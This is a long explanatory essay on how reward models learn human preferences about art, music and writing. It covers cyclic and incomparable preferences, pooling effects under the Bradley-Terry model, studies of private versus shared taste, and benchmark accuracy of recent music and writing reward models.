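Some cycles appear in the data even though nobody's preferences are circular. A person may think about dancing when she compares song A with song B, and about working when she compares song B with song C. Her answers might prove consistent if the developer recorded the purpose of each comparison. Forced choices between incommensurable works also create cycles by chance. Suppose an annotator compares a Michelangelo with each of two Mozart pieces and picks at random both times. Her three answers, including her choice between the Mozart pieces, will form a cycle a quarter of the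 time, even if she has a firm view about which Mozart piece is better.

Munos and colleagues propose a method that can accommodate real cycles. Their preference model takes in two outputs at once and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Since it gives no output a score of its own, it can store any win rates, including 90%, 50% and 50% for the three artists. But there is then no highest score for a generator to aim at. Instead, training looks for a generator that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

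$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone. Here the players are two generators competing to produce the output people prefer, and the equilibrium generator wins at least half the time against any other. With songs A, B and C, each song beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the equilibrium generator produces each song a third of the time.

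In another example, one group always prefers B to A, a second always prefers A to C, and a third always prefers C to B. Each group has no preference within the other two pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, A gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, so a generator that maximises the score produces only A. If the first group grows slightly larger than the others, the generator switches entirely to B. The Nash solution for the original population is 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, and it shifts only gradually as the groups change size.

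The method also handles Mozart and Michelangelo sensibly. Any mixture of Michelangelo and the improved Mozart is an equilibrium, but no equilibrium includes the original Mozart, because the improved one beats him and does just as well against Michelangelo. The annotators' choices leave the balance between Michelangelo and the improved Mozart open, but Munos and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the original generator, which selects a single mixture. Their experiments were on summarising text, with a language model as the judge, so how well this works for art is still unknown.

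### Leaving some pairs unranked

A pairwise model gives a 50% preference probability for two works whether people are indifferent, uncertain or unable to rank them. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that systems designed as optimisers cannot tell these cases apart. A system that maximises one score assumes that all options can be ranked. A system that keeps several objectives separate can list every option that no alternative beats on all of them, but the list will include easy choices as well as hard ones. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list, although the choice between them is easy. A 50-50 split in a system's own probabilities does not identify a hard choice either, because equality and uncertainty can produce the same split.

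The most direct remedy is to let annotators say that they cannot compare two works. Christiano and colleagues gave annotators this option but left the incomparable pairs out of their data. A developer could instead train a model to predict when annotators will choose it. Wang doubts that the answers would be reliable, because few people have the concept of incommensurability and separating it from indifference and uncertainty takes careful thought. Experts might manage it, but a small group of them would not represent the public.

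But annotators could take the small-improvement test without knowing the concept. A developer could ask whether they prefer either of two songs, correct a wrong note in one, and ask again. Annotators who were indifferent should now prefer the corrected song. Those who still have no preference were not indifferent. They may have been uncertain, since one corrected note won't help someone who has little idea how the songs compare. Wang thinks choices alone can never clearly separate the cases.

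A model with ties can represent "no preference" whatever the reason for it. In a simple version, people report a preference only if the gap between two scores is larger than some threshold, say 1. This works for the three artists if the improved Mozart scores 0.6, Michelangelo 0 and Mozart −0.6. People then prefer the improved Mozart to Mozart but have no preference between either of them and Michelangelo.

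But the model fails if we add an improved Michelangelo whom people prefer to the original. Each improvement must be worth more than 1 for people to notice it, so together they are worth more than 2. Yet if people prefer neither improved artist to the other's original, each is at most 1 ahead of that original, so the two leads total at most 2. This is a contradiction, because the two leads must add up to the combined value of the improvements. The model treats ties as near-equality, so it cannot represent two artists who each improve noticeably without becoming preferable to the other.

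A set of utility functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, drop the assumption that a person can rank every pair of lotteries. If her preferences satisfy the other standard conditions, Dubra and colleagues show that a set $U$ of utility functions represents them:

$$p \succsim q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_q[u] \;\text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

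She ranks lottery $p$ at least as high as $q$ exactly when all the functions agree. If they disagree, she has no ranking. The proof requires the prizes to form what mathematicians call a compact metric space, which any finite collection of recordings does. For the four artists, two functions are enough:

| Artist | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart | 3 | 1 |
| Improved Mozart | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Michelangelo | 1 | 3 |
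| Improved Michelangelo | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Both functions put each improved artist above the original, but they disagree about every pair that includes a Mozart and a Michelangelo.

The set can also rank generators whose individual outputs it cannot rank. Suppose one generator tosses a coin and produces the improved Mozart on heads and the improved Michelangelo on tails. Another produces the original Michelangelo on heads and the original Mozart on tails. However the coin lands, the first generator's output is not better than the second's. But the first generator's expected utility is 2.2 on both functions and the second's is 2, so the set ranks the first higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Caspar Hare reached the same conclusion about choices with this structure, because the improved option is certain to bring one improvement or the other.

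Wang suggests a similar approach for AI systems, using several reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights. The system counts one option as better only if all the models agree, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. Wang does not test this proposal. A developer would have to decide which weights are acceptable, and forced choices alone don't provide enough information to do that. Reward models also disagree when they have too little training data, so a system might treat an unfamiliar style of music as incommensurable with everything else.

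### Does choosing show that a ranking existed?

People can choose between very different works without having ranked them. Someone with a free evening goes to a concert or stays at home with a novel, and a jury gives its prize to a poet or a novelist. The person who goes to the concert may have preferred it, or she may have had no preference and simply picked one. She may also have started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. Economists in the tradition of Paul Samuelson infer preferences from choices, but as Wang points out, their theory assumes that preferences are complete.

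People can also choose rationally without a ranking. Amartya Sen holds that an option is justified if it is not worse than any alternative. In Derek Parfit's example, a novelist competes with two poets for a prize. One poet is slightly better than the other, but neither is better or worse than the novelist. On Sen's view, the jury may choose the novelist or the better poet, but not the other poet. Chang thinks that a justified choice also requires the options to be comparable, but she counts two writers on a par as comparable, even though they are unranked.

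This freedom can leave a person worse off. A collector might swap a painting for a manuscript that is neither better nor worse, then swap the manuscript for a slightly worse version of the painting. She could defend each swap separately, but a complete ranking would have prevented the loss. Broome thinks this is not irrational if she has really repudiated her earlier choice, and is puzzling only if she endorses both swaps at once. She could also avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up. The example shows that people without a complete ranking need to keep track of their choices, but not that people have complete rankings.

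Repeated choices are better evidence than a single one. If someone picks a concert over a novel nineteen times out of twenty, even when the novel is replaced with a slightly better one, she almost certainly prefers the concert. If she picks each about half the time, and still does when the orchestra adds a fine encore, the case for a ranking is much weaker. Clear preferences between different kinds of work are common, and Chang points out that a superb example of one kind is nearly always better than a pitiful example of another. Ranking is hardest when works are of roughly similar standing, as they are likely to be for a prize jury or an annotator comparing two good songs.

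Elizabeth Anderson thinks that ranking every work of art by intrinsic aesthetic value would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". She holds that if a comparison serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which work is better. Chang objects that people sometimes need such comparisons, for example when a museum can afford only one of two paintings. This need gives the curators a reason to look for a ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

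Choosing can create the preference it seems to reveal. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can give herself a reason to stay with one by committing to it. Someone who picks the concert may buy a subscription, learn the repertoire and come to prefer concerts to novels. Her later choices would show a consistent preference for concerts, even though she had none on the first evening.

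## Disagreement as error and as difference in taste

Two listeners can each have a complete ranking of the same songs and still disagree. The Bradley-Terry model treats all such disagreement as noise. How much this matters depends on why annotators disagree.

### Why labels vary

Suppose 100 people compare a free-jazz recording with a film theme, and 60 choose the film theme. Some of the other 40 may have chosen the jazz by mistake, because they misclicked, confused the two clips or had stopped listening. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, count this kind of disagreement as noise because it hides the answer researchers are looking for.

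Some people may have had no preference, or found the pieces incommensurable, but had to choose anyway. They may have guessed, or improvised a preference from whatever caught their attention. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. An improvised preference still contains some information. Someone who chose the jazz because of the saxophone cared about the saxophone at that moment, but next week she might notice the drumming and choose the film theme.

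Others may have read the question differently. One person chose the piece she would play at home, and another chose the one that seemed harder to write. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". To measure the effect of mixing two questions, they used comparisons of chatbot answers in which half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels correctly predicted 72.6% of new helpfulness choices. One trained on all the labels, with no record of which question each label answered, correctly predicted 68.2%.

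The rest of the 40 prefer free jazz to film music and would choose it again next month. The slips and guesses are clearly noise, but these choices are not errors, and neither are those of people who accurately answered a different question.

Clearer instructions reduce differences in interpretation, but developers can make them too exact. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers at UCLA wrote such exact rules for classifying television violence that their annotators agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

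Developers often treat disagreement as a fault in the data. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) attributes "substantial label noise" to close comparisons between videos. Its five annotators agreed on 54.7% of pairwise comparisons, but on 77.3% of labels that passed or failed a single video. Corrected for chance, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pass-or-fail labels make sense for checking whether bodies are deformed, motion is physically plausible and the video matches the prompt, as the study did. They would be a poor way to settle whether a film is emotionally moving, because annotators who disagree may all be right about their own responses.

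Forcing people to choose can also create disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether chatbot responses were acceptable. There were 107 prompts with three responses each, and three people judged each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence of several valid cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of responses overall, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% figure therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it doesn't show why.

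### A piece that half the listeners love

Pooling can hide strong preferences completely. Suppose half of a group of listeners are fans of a divisive piece and choose it over a bland one 88% of the time. The other half choose it 12% of the time. Scores fitted to the fans alone would put the divisive piece 2 points ahead, and scores fitted to the others would put it 2 points behind. Pooled together, the listeners choose it at a rate of

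$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.88) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.12) = 0.50$$

so the two pieces get equal scores, exactly as if every listener were indifferent between them.

More data would not reveal the problem. The model predicts an even split and listeners do split evenly, so comparing its predictions with observed rates would show no error. But a model that receives only the prompt and the audio cannot predict individual choices on this pair with better than 50% accuracy, while someone who knew which listeners were fans could predict 88% of them.

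The equal scores also affect what a generator learns to produce. Suppose a third piece is a more polished version of the bland one, and both fans and others choose it over the bland one 60% of the time. If each group separately follows the Bradley-Terry model, the polished piece beats the divisive one in 54% of all comparisons. It gets the highest score of the three, so training would favour it, even though fans would choose the divisive piece over it 83% of the time.

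### When the majority's favourite comes second

Pooling can also reverse the result of a vote. Suppose 55% of listeners rank three songs A, B, C, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers every comparison without error. A beats each of the other songs by 55% to 45%. But the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, with a score of 0.68, compared with 0.15 for A and −0.84 for C.

| Comparison | Data | Best fit |
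|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 37% |
| A beats C | 55% | 73% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

B comes first because the fit preserves average win rates, as it did for Mozart and Michelangelo. A wins 55% of its comparisons, while B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%. C averages 22.5%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option she ranks below it, so an option with more points has a higher average win rate. The theorem assumes unlimited data, annotators who see every pair equally often, and a model that can give each option any score.

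This makes the result depend on which other songs are in the comparison. Nobody ranks C first, but without it the only vote would be between A and B, and A would win. Annotators can also exploit the rule. A's supporters could make A win by claiming to rank the songs A, C, B, even though they prefer B to C. A would still average 55%, but B would fall to 45% and C would rise to 50%.

It is less clear whether B is the wrong winner. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 45% of listeners rank A last. A radio station might reasonably play B, and a record label looking for devoted fans might prefer A. The answer also depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose A's supporters get 10 units of pleasure from A, 1 from B and none from C, while the others get 2 from B, 1 from C and none from A. A then gives 5.5 units on average and B only 1.45. If A's supporters instead get 2 units from A and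 1.9 from B, and nothing changes for the others, B averages 1.9 and A 1.1. The rankings, and therefore the comparisons, are the same in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If something hidden, such as who is choosing, affects people's answers, no method can always recover the order of the options' average utilities from comparisons alone, even unlimited ones. They also show that, apart from some unusual distributions, the fitted order is right if each option's utility varies around its average independently and in the same way. That may be a fair assumption about slips, but it fails for a divisive piece and a bland one, because people's responses to the divisive piece vary much more.

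Another of their results is that an option's Borda count equals its percentile among all the options, averaged over the listeners. The scores therefore don't reflect how strongly each listener feels. A listener's favourite of 100 songs receives the same credit whether she narrowly prefers it or it is the only one that has ever made her cry. This makes the method less sensitive to people with extreme reactions. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad, and give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about grants for poor students. In art, the method disadvantages works that a few people love intensely.

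### How much taste people share

These effects would matter little if people's tastes were nearly the same. Many psychologists used to think that tastes in faces were, because one group's average ratings predicted another's extremely well. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) showed that this inference was mistaken, because averages over many people are reliable even when individuals barely agree. With 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10, the averages have a reliability of 0.90. A reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of votes could be reliable in the same way and still be a poor guide to any one person's taste.

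Hönekopp ran three experiments in which judges rated photographs of faces from 1 to 7 for attractiveness, and rated the same faces again a week later. In the first, 31 people rated 77 faces. In the second, 31 people from three ethnic backgrounds rated 60 faces from the same three backgrounds. In the third, 100 students rated 54 faces. Because everyone rated each face twice, Hönekopp could separate the sources of variation in the ratings:

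| Source of variation | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces that judges in general rate higher or lower | 34.0% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
| A judge's particular liking for a face | 32.7% | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| How generous a judge is to all faces | 12.6% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| Error | 18.2% | 21.9% | 19.2% |

The top row measures shared taste and the next measures private taste. The few per cent left over come from changes between the two sessions. Hönekopp's "beholder index" gives private taste as a fraction of the variation that repeats:

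$$b = \frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{private}} + V_{\text{shared}}}$$

Private taste made up about half of people's stable judgements of faces (0.49, 0.56 and 0.44), and shared taste made up the rest. Counting generosity, a judge's tendency to rate all faces higher, as part of private taste raises the figures to 0.57, 0.65 and 0.57. The lower figures are more relevant to preference learning from pairs, because a generous judge adds the same amount to both faces, which doesn't change which one she prefers.

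These fractions depend heavily on which faces people see. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average ratings, the index rose to 0.84. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 0.35. The amount of private taste hardly changed, but there was far less shared variation among the middling faces. Something similar could happen as image and music generators improve. If annotators compare two competent songs, there may be little difference in quality to agree on, so more of the variation in their choices will be private.

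People agree less about art than about which faces are attractive. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, asked different groups of people about images of faces, natural landscapes, the outsides and insides of buildings, and artworks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, in *Beautiful nature* (2018), participants rated how pleasing the images were and, in another task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. On both measures they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. Such low agreement means only that one person's ratings predict little about another's. It doesn't mean that their tastes are opposed, so the institute exaggerates when it adds that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite.

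In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues had the same people judge both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. The participants again agreed with each other more about the landscapes, but each person's own judgments were equally consistent for both. This is strong evidence that the extra disagreement about buildings was not noise, since noise would also have made each person's judgments of buildings less consistent.

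Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways, while responses to buildings and art depend more on personal experience. Hönekopp's reanalysis suggests that people might instead agree more about the landscapes because these varied more in general appeal than the buildings did, even if private taste was equally strong for both.

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied Hönekopp's method to art. Ninety-five women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces, and private taste made up 75% of taste in the artworks but 40% in the faces. But the women rated how much they liked the artworks and how attractive the faces were, and the word "attractive" may have led them to think more about other people's standards. Leder and colleagues also told half the women to judge by other people's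 taste instead of their own, which changed their ratings of the artworks less than their ratings of the faces. Abstract art is probably an extreme case, and people might agree more about portraits or landscapes in oils.

The closest evidence for music concerns voices. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that preferences among voices were highly individual on every measure of agreement the researchers tried.

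### Why choices cannot show what counts as a mistake

Hönekopp's method identifies variation that does not repeat, but a mistake can repeat too. An annotator may always favour the louder song, or the song by a man, and wish that she didn't. Her choices alone can't show whether this is a bias or part of her taste.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she values, and a planner $p$, which turns her values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is then $\pi = p(R)$. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly cannot infer $R$ from it alone, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

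For example, a listener might always choose the sadder of two songs. She may love sad songs and choose well. She may hate them and reliably choose the song she will enjoy less. Or she may not care about music and choose out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choice between every pair of songs, so more comparisons would not show which is correct.

The second and third explanations are obviously silly, and one might hope to rule them out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this does not work:

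1. Given any explanation of a person's behaviour, a short extra program can apply her planner to her values and produce the behaviour.
2. Given the behaviour, another short program can produce an empty explanation, such as that she values nothing and acts this way regardless.
3. So an empty explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation there is.

Reversing her values is just as easy. If the planner is changed to do with $-R$ what it did with $R$, her behaviour stays the same and the program gains only a couple of minus signs. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty one, because it must specify each of her biases and how strong it is, but this is only a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a programming language in which these small changes take little space.

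The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming that all errors are random. Suppose an annotator picks a jingle over a requiem 70% of the time, so the model scores the jingle 0.85 higher. If tiredness adds 1.35 to the score of anything easy to listen to, her taste actually favors the requiem by 0.5. The data determine only the combined difference of 0.85, not how much of it comes from taste and how much from tiredness. If she chose the requiem more often when rested, we would know that tiredness affects her choices, but we would still have to decide whether her rested choices reflect her taste better.

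Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise. Hume's account of good judges could supply such a premise for taste. If we count choices made through prejudice or haste as mistakes, we can learn something about a person's values from their other choices. Asking people to explain themselves does not avoid the problem entirely, since somebody still has to decide when to believe them.

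Some assumptions are still better than others, despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must already share some assumptions. A few weak assumptions might be enough for a model to infer the rest from data. But a developer who treats all disagreement as error, or none of it, has made a strong assumption that did not come from the data.

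### Labels that express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of training on noise as if it were a signal about people's values. They argue that many labels don't express a real preference, although researchers who want to preserve disagreement usually assume that each one does.

One proposal is to check labels in four ways. Annotators can judge the same item again on another day, judge equivalent items with different wording, see the options in a different order, or judge several items that involve the same value. Real preferences should mostly stay consistent across these checks.

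Ghafouri and colleagues applied the test of time and the test of wording to two existing datasets with ratings out of 100. In PRISM, which contains conversations with chatbots, they found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs. Both figures can be right only if a minority of fairly consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs.

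They looked more closely at 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the prompt and response were identical each time. They judged that 57% showed no real preference, 32% a preference constructed on the spot, 9% a measurement failure such as careless reading, and 2% a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

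These percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent. They also depend on how Ghafouri and colleagues define the categories. The researchers identify the absence of a preference partly by asking whether the content gives people any basis for one, so it is no surprise that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content fell into that category.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When someone rated two prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. Whether two prompts are equivalent is a matter of judgement, and he may have read the second request as an engineering question.

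The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Errors like these don't cancel out when a developer averages many labels. But this does not show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, just as an annotator who always picks the louder song will make the same choices on any retest. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves reward models.

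These data concern conversation and harm, not art, and people's aesthetic judgements may well be more stable. In Hönekopp's experiments, people's ratings of faces a week apart correlated at 0.72 to 0.74. Vessel and colleagues found that individuals were no less consistent when judging the kinds of image that people disagreed about most. But participants in such studies look at images chosen by researchers. Somebody comparing two similar generated songs that she doesn't care about may judge more like the annotator who rated the greetings.

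### What repeated ratings can separate

A developer can find out by asking some annotators the same question twice. Suppose each listener has her own probability $p$ of choosing song A over song B, and her two answers are otherwise independent. Then the rate at which listeners agree with themselves exceeds the rate at which they agree with one another by

$$\text{agreement with self} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

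where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ across listeners. For the divisive piece, listeners agree with themselves 79% of the time and with one another 50% of the time. If everyone were guessing, both figures would be 50%. The pooled vote is an even split in both cases, but the retest tells them apart.

For ratings, there is a similar calculation using correlations. If a rating is the sum of shared taste, private taste and error, private taste makes up roughly this fraction of the stable part:

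$$1 - \frac{\text{correlation between different people}}{\text{correlation between a person's own ratings}}$$

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* measured how consistently people rated unfamiliar faces. Ratings of gender correlated at 0.87 when the same person repeated them and at 0.79 between people, so only about 9% of the stable part of a person's judgement was individual rather than shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so about 40% was individual. Someone who measured only the agreement between people would attribute too much of the disagreement about dominance to error.

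The same test would help to explain why members of the *MusicRL* team agreed with users on only 60% of pairs. If users made the same choice again 80% of the time, much of the disagreement probably came from stable differences in taste, but if they did so only 62% of the time, most of it was probably noise. Repeating 3,000 of the 300,000 comparisons would add 1% to the work and measure how often users agree with themselves to within about two percentage points, provided that the website could recognise returning users.

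The time between the two comparisons affects the result. If annotators hear the pair again after five minutes, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes guesses look like preferences. After a year, their taste may have changed. Even after a week, someone may like a difficult piece more because she has heard it before, and the calculation would count her change of mind as error. A developer could estimate this effect by letting some annotators hear the pieces several times before their first choice.

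Repeating a question also can't distinguish a stable taste from a stable misreading of the question. Hönekopp gave his judges no definition of "attractive", so if a judge always rated faces by how friendly they looked, her answers would count as private taste. A retest also can't show whether a repeated preference for louder songs is a taste or a bias. A developer could investigate by matching the loudness of the two songs and asking again, or by asking annotators what they were listening for and whether they would want loudness to count.

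## How well learned models predict judgements of music and writing

Retesting people shows how much of their taste is stable enough to predict. A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which pairs researchers test it on. Almost any model does well when only one of the songs is in tune, because most people make the same choice, but 65% accuracy may be close to the limit for equally polished songs that divide listeners.

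### Writing without obvious mistakes

Reward models for text can reach 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test that mostly covers safety, factual errors and following instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they choose between two texts when neither contains an obvious mistake.

WritingPreferenceBench is a test with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 categories from poetry and science fiction to product manuals and meeting minutes. Twenty language models wrote all the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers paired texts whose scores differed by at least one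 point and left out pairs with large differences in length.

Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Ying and colleagues conclude that RLHF mainly teaches models to detect objective errors rather than to recognise creativity, style or emotional power.

The average combines some very different results. One of the four models was built to judge mathematics, so its poor results on poems and stories are unsurprising. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, was right on 62.6% of the English pairs. Someone guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost never get more than 55%, so this model had learned something about good writing.

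The results table also seems to contain a mistake. The English figures for the mathematics model and a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, are identical in at least seven of the eight genres and give the same average of 46.8%. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match so closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Leaving out either row raises the overall average only to 53.5%. The mistake would matter more for the finding that larger models do no better than smaller ones, which relies partly on Skywork-Gemma's figures.

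Three other reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The best, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% accuracy in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The 81.8% figure is one model's result in one language, although Ying and colleagues' summary gives it as the accuracy of such models in general. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, and neither did better in English than RM-Mistral-7B, which gives only a score.

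The team also asked 14 general-purpose language models to pick the better text in each pair, and their accuracy averaged 53.9%. Those designed to reason at length did no better than the others, so writing out reasons can't fully explain the best model's 81.8%, and its training may matter more. All the judges, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

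Accuracy also varied widely between genres, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that the models rely on superficial habits. On Chinese poetry, the mathematics model scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs. If so, the two models got 2 and 9 right, and luck could explain much of that gap.

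Luck is less likely to explain the results for the English scripts. Judging by the percentages, there were 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 language-model judges scored below 50%. Three of them seem to have got only 4 pairs right. Random guessing rarely produces scores that low, so their choices probably followed a consistent pattern that conflicted with the annotators' taste.

### The taste of four trained readers

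A pair entered WritingPreferenceBench only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. When three people each choose one of two texts, at least two must agree, so the rule can exclude a pair only if an annotator gave both texts the same mark.

The label still follows the majority, so the test measures shared taste. A model could score 100% without ever predicting the judgement of an annotator who disagreed. The English labels also all come from the same pool of only four people, who had trained for eight hours and discussed their disagreements over practice texts. They judged whether a text was good by a particular set of guidelines, and readers choosing a story for themselves might choose differently.

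The best model may already match the labels about as well as an individual annotator would. An annotator agrees with the majority on every unanimous pair and, on average, on two thirds of the pairs that split two to one. If half the pairs split that way, the average annotator would match 83% of the labels, even with her own votes counted in the majority.

The pairs are also less closely matched than the design suggests. The standard deviation of length is three times as large for the preferred English texts as for the rejected ones, so the two texts in some pairs must differ in length. In Chinese, the median rejected text received a mark of 1, which under the guidelines means awkward wording or a rigid template. Some pairs therefore compare good writing with clumsy writing, and a model can predict those preferences with little ability to judge style.

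### Music since MusicRL

The *MusicRL* reward model predicted 60% of users' choices in 2024. Herremans and Roy point out that its 300,000 comparisons remain private, so other researchers cannot test their models on them. More recent projects have used open data and reported higher accuracy.

*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these new datasets. Thirty-one annotators compared 4,027 pairs of pieces by 23 music generators. For each pair, they chose the more musical piece and the one that fitted the request better, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team set aside 500 pairs for testing, and also tested models on 1,340 votes from Music Arena, the public site where visitors compare generators.

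Ma and colleagues trained their own reward model, CMI-RM, first on 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that can process audio. They kept a label only if Qwen3-Omni chose the same piece when they swapped the order. They then trained CMI-RM on about 6,600 human judgements. Although the machine labels supplied no first-hand experience of music, leaving them out lowered average accuracy on the 500 test pairs from 76% to 72%.

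*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and used only human judgements. Its model learned from about 17,500 pairs. Most came from choices by crowdworkers and visitors to Music Arena, and the rest came from SongEval, a collection of songs rated by professional musicians. The table compares the two models with a model trained directly on the SongEval ratings, one trained on ratings of production quality, and three general-purpose models.

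| Model | Music Arena votes | Musicality labels |
|---|---|---|
| SongEval's model | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| CMI-RM | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| TuneJury | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Production quality score | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.6% | 60.4% |

CMI-RM has an advantage in the last column because it was trained on other pairs from the same dataset. On Music Arena votes, the three specialised models of taste score within about two points of one another.

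*MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model of the same name, trained to write a critique of a complete song's coherence, memorability, vocals, structure and musicality, and then score each from 1 to 5. On 200 unseen songs from SongEval, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the experts' mean ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same guidelines but no special training, scored 0.57.

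MuseCritic predicted 71.35% of votes on 733 pairs of songs from Music Arena. CMI-RM got only one fewer pair right and SongEval's model only four fewer, so the test can't show which of the three is best. Zhuang and colleagues also trained a version of MuseCritic without the critiques. Its scores had more than twice the squared error when compared with experts' scores, but it ranked the songs just as well. Since preference learning from pairs depends only on order, the critiques would add little to predictions of which song people choose.

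### How accurate could a model be?

To check their labels, Ma and colleagues had annotators judge the 500 test pairs again. The new judgements matched the original musicality labels 75.2% of the time, less often than CMI-RM's predictions did. Agreement between two people is not an upper limit on a model's accuracy, so this result does not mean that the model had learned musicality better than people.

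Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would choose the more popular of two pieces. Two annotators picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, but a model that always names the more popular piece matches a random annotator with probability $p$, which is at least as high. Averaging over all pairs gives

$$\text{agreement} = \mathbb{E}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right], \qquad \text{best possible accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[p]$$

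When annotators agree with one another 75.2% of the time, the best possible accuracy on this test is somewhere between 75% and 86%. It would be 85.5% if annotators split 85.5% to 14.5% on every pair, and 75.2% if they agreed unanimously on about half the pairs and split evenly on the rest. CMI-RM's 78.2% could therefore be close to the limit or several points below it, and finding out would require more judgements per pair.

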